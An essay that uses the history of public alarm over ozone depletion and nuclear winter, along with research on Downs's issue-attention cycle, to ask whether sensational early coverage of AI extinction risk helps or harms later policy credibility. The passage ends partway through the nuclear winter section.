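# Does early sensational attention help or harm later policy credibility on AI risk?

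## How public attention rises and fades, and how credibility can be measured

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Warnings about it drew heavy press coverage in 2012, 2014–15, 2023 and September 2026. Some of that coverage was sensational, meaning that its prominence, imagery or certainty went beyond the evidence, even when the warning itself was sober.

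People who want governments to act on AI risk disagree about whether sensational coverage helps them. A headline can alert a minister to a danger they would otherwise never have heard of. But if years pass and nothing terrible happens, the same headline can make the people who gave the warning look foolish, and a minister who remembers it may discount what they say next. The disagreement is hard to settle because both effects can be real at once. A wave of coverage (a period in which coverage rises well above its earlier level and then falls) might win over one official and put off another, or help for a year and hurt for the following ten. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the 2014 headlines, which makes their effect harder to measure.

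This dispute is about policy credibility, meaning the readiness of officials and legislators to treat a group's warnings as grounds for action. The waves of attention to AI risk are recent, and their consequences are still unfolding. Four older issues each went through at least one wave of alarm long enough ago for us to see what governments did next: ozone depletion, nuclear winter (the prediction that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet after a nuclear war), genetically modified crops and climate change.

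### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Most accounts of why attention fades go back to *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an article by the economist Anthony Downs. Downs had watched American interest in pollution rise within a few years, much faster than the environment had changed. He concluded that public alarm follows its own pattern, which he named the issue-attention cycle and divided into five stages.

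In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are already worried, but the public takes little notice. Downs thought conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public becomes interested, citing racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States. Alarmed discovery comes next, often after a dramatic series of events such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967. Political scientists call a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Downs noticed that a kind of euphoria accompanies the alarm. He thought Americans press their leaders to claim that every problem can be solved without changing the structure of society.

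Then people begin to realize that a real solution would take a great deal of money. It would also require sacrifices from large groups, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit them. For example, cars cause smog and traffic jams, but millions of people like having them. Interest gradually declines as some people get discouraged, some push a threatening subject out of mind, and others get bored. By this time, another issue is usually entering its own period of alarmed discovery. The old one passes into the long post-problem stage, where it regains attention only occasionally.

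Downs thought that only some issues behave this way, and that those issues tend to have three characteristics. First, a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. Second, the suffering comes from social arrangements that significantly benefit a majority or a powerful few. Third, the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them. For example, people were interested in the causes of the riots while riots were on television every night, but much less interested afterwards.

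Extinction risk from AI fits this description, though not neatly. It meets the first condition in an extreme form, because nobody suffers from it yet and so no daily experience keeps it in anyone's mind. The companies that build AI systems, and the people who use them, benefit from the activity that creates the risk. The condition about excitement is harder to apply. The subject lends itself to film imagery, unlike traffic congestion, but extinction cannot serve as a focusing event in advance. Only lesser incidents can, and people will argue over whether they are evidence of the greater danger.

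For the question of early attention, the most important part of the article is what Downs wrote about the aftermath. He did not expect attention to fall back to where it began. Problems that have been through the cycle, he argued, almost always get more attention, effort and concern on average than problems the public has yet to discover. One reason is that governments create institutions and programs at the peak, and these outlive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency set up for President Johnson's War on Poverty, which was still running programs after poverty had left the center of public debate. (It did not run them forever. A successor agency replaced it in 1975, and that one closed in 1981.)

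If Downs was right, a wave of public attention leaves an issue higher on the agenda even after the public has moved on, which is a point in favor of early alarm. But his claim is about issues, not the credibility of the people who raise them. Poverty could stay higher on the agenda even if officials stopped listening to the people who first raised it.

### Tests and criticisms

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. The political scientists Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in US federal government records. They coded all 2,071 changes they could find in federal organizations between March 1933 and July 1982 as initiations (a new body), successions (a new body replacing an old one) or terminations. They reasoned that creating or replacing an organization takes an explicit decision because an organization needs a law, a staff and a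 budget, whereas a budget can grow without anyone paying attention.

Government activity had a clear peak decade in almost every policy area. To compare these peaks with public concern, Peters and Hogwood used 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In seven of the twelve areas they could match, government activity peaked in the same decade as public attention. In four, including the environment, it peaked in the decade after. Government activity peaked first only in social welfare. The pattern is weaker for brand-new organizations alone, whose creation peaked in the same decade as public attention in five areas, in the decade after in four, and in the decade before in three. Decades are a coarse unit, and Peters and Hogwood called the result tentative. Still, if governments sometimes respond up to a decade late, a wave of attention that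 has produced no law after two or three years has not necessarily failed.

Peters and Hogwood also tested the claim that activity settles above its old level. In five policy areas, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. That figure deserves some caution. Housing also peaked in the 1940s, but Peters and Hogwood counted 16 changes in the 1930s and an average of about 16 per decade after the peak, so it shows no such rise. Education, which they include among the five, had its busiest decade in the 1970s, at the very end of their data. The lasting increase that Downs described therefore seems real in several areas, but it does not always occur.

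Peters and Hogwood observed that a new issue first has to be established as a legitimate concern of government, while an issue that already has an agency has passed that test. Later arguments about it don't have to settle that question again. They also pointed out that Downs never made clear whether the public realizes the cost before or after the government has acted. The order matters for early alarm because an agency set up during the euphoria will still exist when the public realizes the cost, but if the public realizes the cost first, the government may never set one up.

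Outside the United States the evidence is more mixed. Michael Howlett tested the cycle against Canadian data on nuclear energy and acid rain and found little support for it. Soroka (1999), in *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited*, replied that Howlett's tests had major flaws in their data, statistics and reading of the theories, though Soroka also found empirical problems with the theories. Lörcher and Neverla (2015), in *The Dynamics of Issue Attention in Online Communication on Climate Change*, reviewed later research and concluded that the cycle fits several issues but is not universally valid. The cycle also varies by country. In one comparison they cite, reports from the UN's climate science panel prompted extra press coverage in Germany but not in Australia or India. They also repeat the more basic criticism that the cycle describes how attention moves without explaining why. Nisbet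 and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, similarly complained that scholars had observed many waves of attention but done little to specify or test a theory of them.

Other critics have objected that Downs ignored the links between issues and the attention that new institutions sustain. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) modeled newspapers, legislatures and similar arenas as having a limited carrying capacity, so that problems compete for places and need constant drama to keep them. On this view, an issue may leave the news because something else happened, even though people believe in it as much as before. The objection is a little unfair to Downs, who mentioned rival issues and expected institutions to persist, but he missed that institutions can generate coverage as well as survive its decline.

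*Prospects for environmental communication based on 25 years of newspaper coverage* (Lyytimäki, 2015) followed how the Finnish newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* reported on eutrophication, the over-enrichment of water that causes algal blooms. Exceptionally large blooms in the summer of 1997 were a clear focusing event, bringing dramatic pictures and criticism of the authorities for being unprepared. Partly in response, Finland set up a national algae monitoring network in 1998, which has sent journalists a steady flow of press releases ever since. Coverage returned every summer instead of passing through Downs's stages and fading.

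### Coverage, concern, salience and credibility

People arguing about whether a wave of attention helped or hurt often switch between four different quantities. Coverage is the easiest to count. Lyytimäki divided the number of articles each month that used certain search terms by everything the newspaper printed, because the paper had changed size over the years. But only about a quarter of the articles that mentioned climate change were mainly about it, and telling sober coverage from sensational coverage requires reading the articles.

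Public concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks. It can be measured by putting the same question to comparable samples before and after a wave of attention, as Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) did in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*. In the autumn of 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. Television stories about global warming in the researchers' sample rose from 12 in the preceding three months to 224 in the next three, and newspaper stories rose from 214 to 519. The researchers surveyed 688 adults just before the campaign and 725 just after it. People had noticed the debate and held their views more firmly. Yet national opinion had barely moved, because strong Democrats had shifted toward the administration's position while strong Republicans had become less inclined to support it.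 Average opinion can therefore stay flat even when a wave makes a message more believable to one party and less believable to the other, which is a loss for anyone who needs votes from both.

Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds at a given moment. Researchers usually measure it with the Gallup question that Peters and Hogwood used, which asks people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. Someone who is quite worried about AI when asked about it may never think to name it. A known weakness of the question is that wars and recessions crowd out other issues, so a low figure need not mean indifference. Press coverage seems to mainly affect salience. *The Public Agenda*, an introduction to research on how news shapes what people think about, argues that heavy coverage makes a topic more prominent without settling how people feel about it.

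Policy credibility is the hardest of the four to observe, because it lies in officials' opinions of a particular group, and no standing poll tracks those opinions. Records of what legislators talk about provide some evidence. Dyck, Blidook and Soroka, for instance, coded the oral questions that members of Canada's parliament asked between 1988 and 1999. But a question can be hostile, and the creation of a new agency does not show whose warning led to it. Better signs of credibility are whether committees invite the group to testify, whether official reports and bills cite its work or adopt its proposals, and whether governments hire its members. A sign of damaged credibility is that officials bring up the group's old warnings as a reason to ignore a new one. The best evidence would be two comparable warnings from the same people, some years apart, with a stronger or weaker official response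 to the second. Such pairs are uncommon, and other conditions usually change between the two warnings.

Officials may also believe a warning but keep quiet about it. The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of positions a politician can hold at a given time without serious political damage. Sensational coverage could widen that range enough for a minister to mention human extinction without ridicule, but still not improve the standing of the people who supplied the headline. It could also narrow the range if the subject comes to sound like science fiction.

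### False alarms and expired forecasts

The main argument that early alarm does harm rests on the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to later warnings because no harm followed earlier ones. Unlike the shepherd boy in the Aesop fable that gave the effect its name, most people who warn of a risk do not lie, and the public may be more patient with honest warnings. Field studies of false alarms have tested how large the effect is.

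Whether a warning counts as a false alarm depends partly on its wording. A prediction of famine by 1985 is wrong if 1985 passes without famine. A statement that AI could cause human extinction gives no date, so the passing of time alone can never refute it. This protects the speaker, but an undated warning cannot build a record of success either, and listeners may get tired of it and treat it as refuted anyway. Forecasts that give a probability are in between. A forecast of a one-in-ten chance of disaster by 2030 is not wrong if no disaster happens, although headlines may well have left out the "one in ten". When a government heeds a warning and prevents the harm, the result looks just like a false alarm to outside observers.

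The environmental movement that Downs wrote about also made forecasts that didn't come true. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Ecological Economics* recounts how prominent environmentalists of the 1970s, encouraged by the public's new interest, published best-sellers predicting that continued growth would soon exhaust food and other resources. By the early 1980s those predictions had lost credibility, and environmentalists faced a populist backlash. The cry-wolf effect is only one possible explanation, because the same account mentions that people were by then more worried about unemployment and recession, and feared that environmental rules would slow the economy. Both worries would have hurt environmentalists even without the failed predictions.

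Repetition can also make a claim seem more plausible. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this an availability cascade: people believe a claim more readily because they keep hearing it, which leads more people to repeat it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, but support won by repetition may not survive an organized reply. Grist's *Americans and Climate Change* similarly predicts that the longer-term success of climate campaigns will depend on whether their central messages survive counterattack.

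### What to ask of each case

Five questions make it possible to compare issues as different as crops and nuclear war.

- What exactly did people claim, and did they attach a date or a probability? The scientist's statement and the newspaper's version of it need separate answers.
- How did coverage rise and fall, and did it settle above its earlier level?
- What policy followed, and how soon? A law that comes after a wave may owe nothing to it, since a single focusing event can produce both, so it helps to know whether the people who wrote the law cited the warning.
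- Did the claim hold up? Some claims fail outright, others shrink when better models arrive, and a few turn out to have been too mild.
- How did officials, journalists and other scientists treat the messengers afterwards? This is the closest of the five to policy credibility, and the answer can differ from the fate of the issue. Campaigners may get their law and lose their reputation, or keep the respect of every committee they address and get nothing passed.

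## Ozone depletion: early alarm followed by a successful treaty

Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 12 to 40 kilometers up, absorbs most of the ultraviolet sunlight that damages skin, eyes and crops. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a short paper in *Nature* arguing that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy some of this ozone. CFCs were the propellant in spray cans and the coolant in refrigerators. Manufacturers liked them because they are not toxic or flammable and react with almost nothing. Molina and Rowland pointed out that this low reactivity also lets CFCs persist in the lower atmosphere. Rain does not wash them out of the air and the oceans barely absorb them, so they drift upward until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

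A free chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms bond and release the chlorine, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and that, at the production rates of the time, their concentration would eventually reach 10 to 30 times its existing level. The harm would also lag behind the emissions and keep growing for some time after anyone noticed it, so a government that waited for visible damage would be acting late.

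All this came from calculation, and nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Molina and Rowland wrote only that "important consequences may result". Rowland was less restrained in private. *The Hole Story* (1992), a skeptical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that he told his wife the work was going well "but it looks like the end of the world". It also reports that the two chemists predicted ozone would fall by 7 to 13 percent over the next hundred years, a forecast nobody could check within a politician's career.

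### From spray cans to the 1978 ban

Ozone was already a political subject before the concern over CFCs. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* (Morrisette, 1989) traces the issue to the American debate of the early 1970s over supersonic airliners, whose exhaust some scientists expected to erode the ozone layer. CFCs connected the issue to products people used at home. Annual sales of CFC spray cans had reached 2.3 billion by 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

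Press coverage increased sharply in the autumn of 1974, after Molina and Rowland presented their results to the American Chemical Society and called for an end to CFC propellants. Aerosol sales fell before any federal rule existed. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from IGSD, an environmental policy institute in Washington, describes the 1974 warning and the call for a boycott as having an impact separate from that of the later treaty. But switching to a pump spray or a roll-on required almost no sacrifice from shoppers, so the fall in sales does not show that they were very frightened.

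According to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, Oregon banned CFC aerosols early, while DuPont, the largest producer, refused to admit there was a problem. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued release at 1973 rates would eventually remove about 7 percent of the ozone, with a possible range of 2 to 20 percent. It advised waiting up to two years before regulating, to allow more measurements. Federal agencies still announced within weeks that they would phase out nonessential CFC aerosols, and the ban took effect in October 1978.

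The first wave of alarm produced a national law in about four years, without a focusing event or any measurement of damage. But the law was narrow. Resources for the Future's *Spray cans and ozone depletion* noted that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also considering limits on other uses, but that CFCs were important in refrigeration, air conditioning and plastics, where the economic trade-offs were harder.

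### The lull of the early 1980s

The ban seems to have reduced the pressure for further regulation. It cut American use enough to lower world production, and according to a later National Academies report, the problem looked for a while as if it might resolve itself. Estimates of the damage also shrank. By 1984, according to Reason, the academy had concluded that total ozone might even rise by 1 percent. Other gases in the air were expected to offset the effect of CFCs. Scientists had by then largely dropped related worries about supersonic aircraft and nitrogen fertilizers. The Reagan administration let the EPA's plans for wider limits lapse. An observer in 1984 could reasonably have called the alarm of 1974 overdone.

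But many of the programs and legal requirements that the alarm had prompted were still in place. Congress had told NASA in 1975 to study the upper atmosphere, and NASA (2023), in a history of its environmental work, describes ozone monitoring as the field where it first distinguished itself. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 required the EPA to regulate substances that it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere. When the EPA did nothing further, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental law group, sued it in 1984 and obtained a timetable that forced a decision in 1987. None of this depended on public attention, which is consistent with Downs's account of the aftermath.

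Diplomats had also been negotiating under the UN Environment Programme since 1982, and in March 1985 twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs but committed its members to research and cooperation. The paper announcing the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole came out two months after the signing, so the discovery could not have led to the convention, although Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* presents it as the cause. By then, officials and scientists in several governments had spent years learning the chemistry and one another's positions. CFC production was also growing again, by several percent a year, and the National Academies report gives this as one of the main reasons that interest in regulation revived.

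### The Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 British scientists reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station at Halley Bay had fallen by around 40 percent. This alarming finding went almost unreported in the press for six months. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, dates the first press report to November, when the *New York Times* covered NASA satellite results that mapped the loss. That article was also the first public use of the word "hole".

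No model had predicted losses on this scale. In 1974 Molina and Rowland had cautioned that they considered only reactions between gases, and that scientists knew essentially nothing about reactions involving particles in the stratosphere. Those particle reactions turned out to explain the losses. Thin ice clouds form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on them leave chlorine in a form that destroys ozone when the sun returns in spring.

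When governments met in Montreal in September 1987, the idea that CFCs had caused the ozone hole was one hypothesis among several. Other proposed causes were shifting winds and the solar cycle. NASA was flying research aircraft into the hole that month to settle the question, but it announced the first results, which pointed to chlorine, on September 30, two weeks after the delegates had signed the treaty on September 16. The delegates had the 1974 theory, a large international assessment of the science and projections of what growing CFC production would do, but they did not know what had caused the hole. Sean Davis, a climate scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), writes in The Conversation's *Ozone hole is both environmental success story and global threat* (2018) that the risks of CFCs were less certain then than the risks of greenhouse gases are now.

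The Montreal Protocol committed its first members, about two dozen nations, to halving CFC production by the end of the century. The US Senate ratified it unanimously in March 1988. The next day, a NASA panel reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had been declining by 0.2 percent a year for 17 years. In 1990, 93 governments agreed to phase out most CFCs completely by 2000 and set up a $240 million fund to help poorer countries switch.

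Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, disputes the common account that credits a frightened public. He cites an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern. Dialogue Earth concludes from the same poll that governments can act on an issue that isn't a top public priority. The poll is limited evidence because it was taken after the signing, when some people may have thought the problem was being handled. Still, it counts against the idea that public fear forced the treaty through, and the negotiators instead had a moderately worried public that did not oppose them.

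Industry's position also explains much of the treaty's success. DuPont had studied substitutes in the 1970s but shelved the work when regulation looked unlikely. American producers had already lost the spray-can market, while many European competitors still had theirs. If limits were coming, the Americans preferred a treaty that bound everyone over a US law that bound only them. Their trade association endorsed international limits in 1986. Even so, according to the Centre for Public Impact, DuPont representatives told Congress in 1987 that there was no imminent crisis and that the science was inconclusive. Time's retrospective on the Reagan years also stresses business support and the market for alternatives.

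The warnings mattered even though substitutes made the treaty cheap enough to sign. DuPont had little reason to develop a more expensive chemical until it expected governments to restrict the old one, and governments were considering restrictions because of a dispute that began in 1974. The early alarm probably mattered most because it led to a law, a research program and a credible threat of regulation. The discovery of the ozone hole then gave officials a reason to use them.

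### The Arctic hole that did not appear

On February 3, 1992, NASA scientists called a press conference at short notice after measuring unusually high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Northern Hemisphere. According to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, they said an ozone hole might cover most of Canada, northern New England and northern Europe that spring, with losses of up to 30 percent over Toronto and Boston. Canada's environment ministry recommended keeping children under 18 indoors all spring, but within a week softened its advice to "normal prudence".

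*Time* put the story on its cover and told readers the threat was "here and now". Senator Al Gore spoke of a hole over Kennebunkport, the town in Maine where President Bush had a summer home. The Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

Then the Arctic warmed and the icy clouds melted. By late February the chlorine monoxide had dropped sharply, and no hole opened that spring. Reason quoted an unnamed NASA scientist who thought the agency "really jumped the gun". It also quoted a NOAA meteorologist, Melvyn Shapiro, who said the affair was "about money", since NASA was seeking a large increase for its climate program. Another NOAA scientist could not understand why NASA had not told the public that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines the previous June had made the year exceptional.

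That last complaint seems the fairest. The danger depended on the weather staying cold, and perhaps on a volcano, and neither condition was prominent in what the public heard. Still, the scientists had not strictly made a false prediction, because the measurements were real and they had said "might".

The accusation of scaremongering reached Congress in 1995. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Representatives Dana Rohrabacher, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle used a House hearing to blame the 1992 press release for the earlier deadline, and said environmentalist scare tactics lay behind it. In the transcript published by the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower-protection group, DeLay contrasts his preferred scientists with "Chicken Little approaches to the environment". Doolittle was sponsoring a bill to block the phase-out.

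The policy survived even though the Arctic hole had not appeared. Other countries moved their own deadlines forward in November 1992, months after that became clear, and the American ban took effect by 1996.

The failed warning did so little harm partly because the decision did not rest on it alone. Time's *The ozone vanishes and not just over the south pole* mentions that a 1990 law already called for a faster phase-out if new evidence showed a greater threat, and that Germany had already pledged to stop production by 1995. The Antarctic hole also came back every spring, whatever happened in the north. Later evidence also weakened some of the critics' doubts. In 1992 Reason magazine questioned whether global ozone was declining, but *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, an essay on the campaign against CFC controls, reports springtime losses of up to 30 percent in the Arctic later in the decade.

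Opponents of regulation remembered the early alarm about ozone. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lieberman presented ozone as the precedent for what he called the manipulation of climate science. This is some evidence of lost credibility, though critics like these might well have opposed the new rules anyway.

The 1992 episode offers little reassurance about AI, because by the time NASA's warning failed, scientists had established the cause of ozone loss and governments had signed a treaty. Warnings about human extinction from AI more closely resemble the ozone warnings of 1974 to 1984, when the danger was calculated rather than observed and the estimates kept changing. The institutions of ozone advocates survived that decade, but a hole was forming over Antarctica that would soon prove the advocates right.

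### Why people could picture it

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000) asks why ozone depletion caught on with a public that knew little science, while climate change did not. He gives two reasons. First, ozone came with what he calls bridging metaphors, images from popular culture that let people follow the idea without learning the chemistry. The New American's *Ozone hole again in the news but minus the alarmism* quotes his description of lethal rays penetrating a damaged shield, an image familiar to anyone who had watched *Star Trek*. Second, the hole created a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk with some bearing on daily life. He thought climate change had neither advantage.

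Ungar's explanation fits the timing of the coverage in 1985 and a poll cited by Reason, in which 94 percent of Americans had heard of the thinning ozone layer by 1992. It fits less well with the low ranking that Pielke cites. People can easily understand a danger and still rank it below contaminated tap water. The "hole" metaphor was slightly wrong, since the ozone there is thin, not absent, but the error did not mislead anyone about what to do. The shield image led straight to a short list of chemicals that a few companies made. A vivid image of a danger helps legislators less when it doesn't suggest what to prohibit.

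### The ozone layer today

The original claim held up, though it proved far too mild for Antarctica. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, reported in its September bulletin (WMO, 2026) that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over the continent. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. Journalists could have reported a triumph one year and a relapse the next, even though the long-term trend had not changed.

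The last full UN assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next assessment is due in full at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page. Recovery may take longer than projected, partly because the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material. The exemption assumes that only 0.5 percent escapes, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are much higher. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

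## Nuclear winter: publicity before peer review, and a revision that hurt

The ozone layer also came up in research on nuclear war, when scientists realized in 1973 that large nuclear fireballs would produce gases that destroy ozone. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that earlier studies had missed the smoke from cities and forests that the bombs would set on fire. Within two years, tens of millions of people had heard that this smoke could cause a "nuclear winter". Like the CFC theory of 1974, the prediction came from calculation. But no observation like the discovery of the ozone hole could settle it, because a full test would require a nuclear war.

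### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash from a nuclear explosion can ignite buildings kilometers away. Where there is plenty to burn and little wind, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from every side and sends it up in a hot central column, along with soot. Because soot is black, it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which lifts the soot higher.

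Rain and other processes clear smoke from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years while winds spread it around the globe. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so land cools quickly, the oceans cool much more slowly, and rainfall declines. Even small changes like these can harm farming. A 1975 report from the National Academy of Sciences estimated that cooling of only 1°C would nearly eliminate wheat growing in Canada.

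Researchers disagree most about the fires and the smoke. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, lists the height at which smoke enters the atmosphere among the assumptions that vary most between studies. Some modelers pick a height, while others simulate the fire. That choice can determine whether the predicted result is a global famine or a slight, temporary cooling.

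### The campaign of 1983

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan made the first full calculation of the cooling. People usually call them TTAPS, after their initials. Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, was famous for the television series *Cosmos*. He had come to the subject through Mars, where spacecraft measurements in 1971 showed that a global dust storm was cooling the surface.

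In April 1983 nearly 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to go over the results. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), the campaign hired a public relations agency the same month. Sagan presented the results to the public on October 30 in *Nuclear Winter* (1983), an article in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with more than 20 million readers. A two-day conference opened in Washington the next day, Halloween, and Sagan told the audience he wished his subject "were only a ghost story", as Fellman recounts in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. The history blog All Our Yesterdays calls the conference "an extended, staged press release". The paper with the calculations appeared in *Science* on December 23.

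Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* implies that *Science* had already accepted the nuclear winter paper when Sagan decided to go to the popular press, so critics were not quite right to complain that the publicity came before peer review. Still, for almost eight weeks most scientists could read the conclusion in a Sunday supplement but could not check the work behind it.

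After the conference, Sagan toured college campuses to publicize the warning and joined the television discussion that followed *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war. Knoblauch (2014), a historian of Cold War culture, estimates that the television appearance alone brought the warning to tens of millions of Americans.

The claims were stronger in *Parade* than in *Science*. *Nuclear winter*, the TTAPS group's paper in *Science*, described its results as "necessarily imprecise" and calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Sagan gave *Parade* readers only the colder figure. He added that a war of just 100 megatons would be almost as bad if the bombs fell on cities, and that there seemed to be "a real possibility" of human extinction. He admitted that the group might have missed something that would make the effects milder,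 but argued that past surprises had mostly been for the worse.

Sagan addressed policymakers that winter in *Foreign Affairs*. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) he proposed a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war would trigger a climatic catastrophe. The two superpowers had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons, so he concluded that they should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of that.

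Sagan acknowledged the model's main weakness in the essay. It was one-dimensional, so it tracked how smoke moved up and down but ignored its spread across the globe. He reported preliminary estimates that winds would reduce the northern cooling by about 30 percent, such as from 40°C to 30°C, but left this correction out of the rest of the essay "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out an effect that might have made the cold last longer, so he was not just choosing the numbers that suited him. But a margin of safety like this looks like exaggeration to someone who doubts the conclusion, and Sagan was using that conclusion to ask governments to give up most of their nuclear weapons.

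### Nuclear autumn

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate modelers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model in which winds could carry warmth in from the oceans. They published *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had made his case. They expected a July war to cool land in the northern middle latitudes by an average of roughly 10 to 15°C, and the cooling to ease much sooner than in the original theory. They now considered that theory's global apocalypse extremely unlikely, and thought the weather would be more like fall than winter. Their result became popularly known as "nuclear autumn."

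The name "nuclear autumn" makes the result sound milder than it was. Sagan's essay had cited an estimate that cooling of 12 to 15°C would eliminate wheat and corn production in the United States, so a nuclear autumn in July could still ruin a harvest. The revision mainly weakened the arguments that nuclear war could cause human extinction and that nuclear winter had a sharp threshold, but Sagan had relied on both when he told governments what to do.

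Other scientists objected to how the group had presented its work. The atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in January 1986 that research on nuclear winter had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity. That November the *Wall Street Journal* printed *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (1986) by Russell Seitz, who declared the theory dead and grouped it with the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". Seitz opened by quoting Sagan's statement in his *Foreign Affairs* essay that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims.

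Some of this hostility was political. Sagan was a known opponent of the arms race, and his critics included supporters of Reagan's military buildup. According to Knoblauch, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway place the dispute within a wider "right-wing turn against science". Sagan's political critics would probably have attacked the theory however he announced it. Thompson and Schneider's objection is harder to attribute to politics, because it came from a better model.

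The TTAPS group stood by its theory. In *Climate and Smoke*, their 1990 review of the research, Turco, Toon and colleagues wrote that the many corrections had largely cancelled out, leaving "relatively minor changes" in the predicted effects. But the *New York Times* headlined its story "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back". Improved models from the early 1990s still showed land cooling by 10 to 20°C, according to Scouras and colleagues.

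The nuclear winter theory lost standing because the first number most people heard was close to the most frightening one, so every later correction looked like a retreat. The cry-wolf effect cannot explain the loss, because no nuclear war occurred that could have proved the prediction wrong.

### The Kuwait oil fires

Sagan made one prediction that events could test. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. He debated this on national television with Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist who expected the smoke to stay low and wash out within days.

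Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells, and crews did not cap the last one until November. It was dark at noon under the smoke, and temperatures around the Persian Gulf fell by several degrees. But little of the smoke reached the stratosphere, and the Asian harvests were unharmed. In *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes.

The failed prediction was evidence against one step of the theory, since sunlight had not lifted the smoke nearly as far as Sagan feared. It was much weaker evidence about burning cities, because the wells were separate fires scattered across a desert, whereas the most severe predictions depend on firestorms that drive smoke upward from the start. Scouras and colleagues report that sunlight has since been observed lifting smoke, though they call the process poorly understood. The damage to Sagan's reputation as a forecaster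 was more straightforward, because he had given a specific warning to a large audience and within months everyone could see that he was wrong.

Sagan's biographers have tended to see his nuclear winter campaign as, in Paul Rubinson's phrase, "an embarrassing misadventure in an otherwise admirable scientific career". In 1992 members of the National Academy of Sciences rejected his nomination. The campaign may have lost him votes, but so may his fame, which some colleagues had resented for years. Two years later the academy gave him its medal for using science in the public interest.

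### What the superpowers did with the warning

Policymakers in Washington took an interest in nuclear winter for several years. Congress held a hearing on the smoke problem in September 1982, before the campaign began, and repeatedly called Sagan and his critics to testify in 1984 and 1985. It also ordered the Defense Department to review the science and its consequences for policy. Sagan had considerable policy credibility, as measured by invitations to speak before committees.

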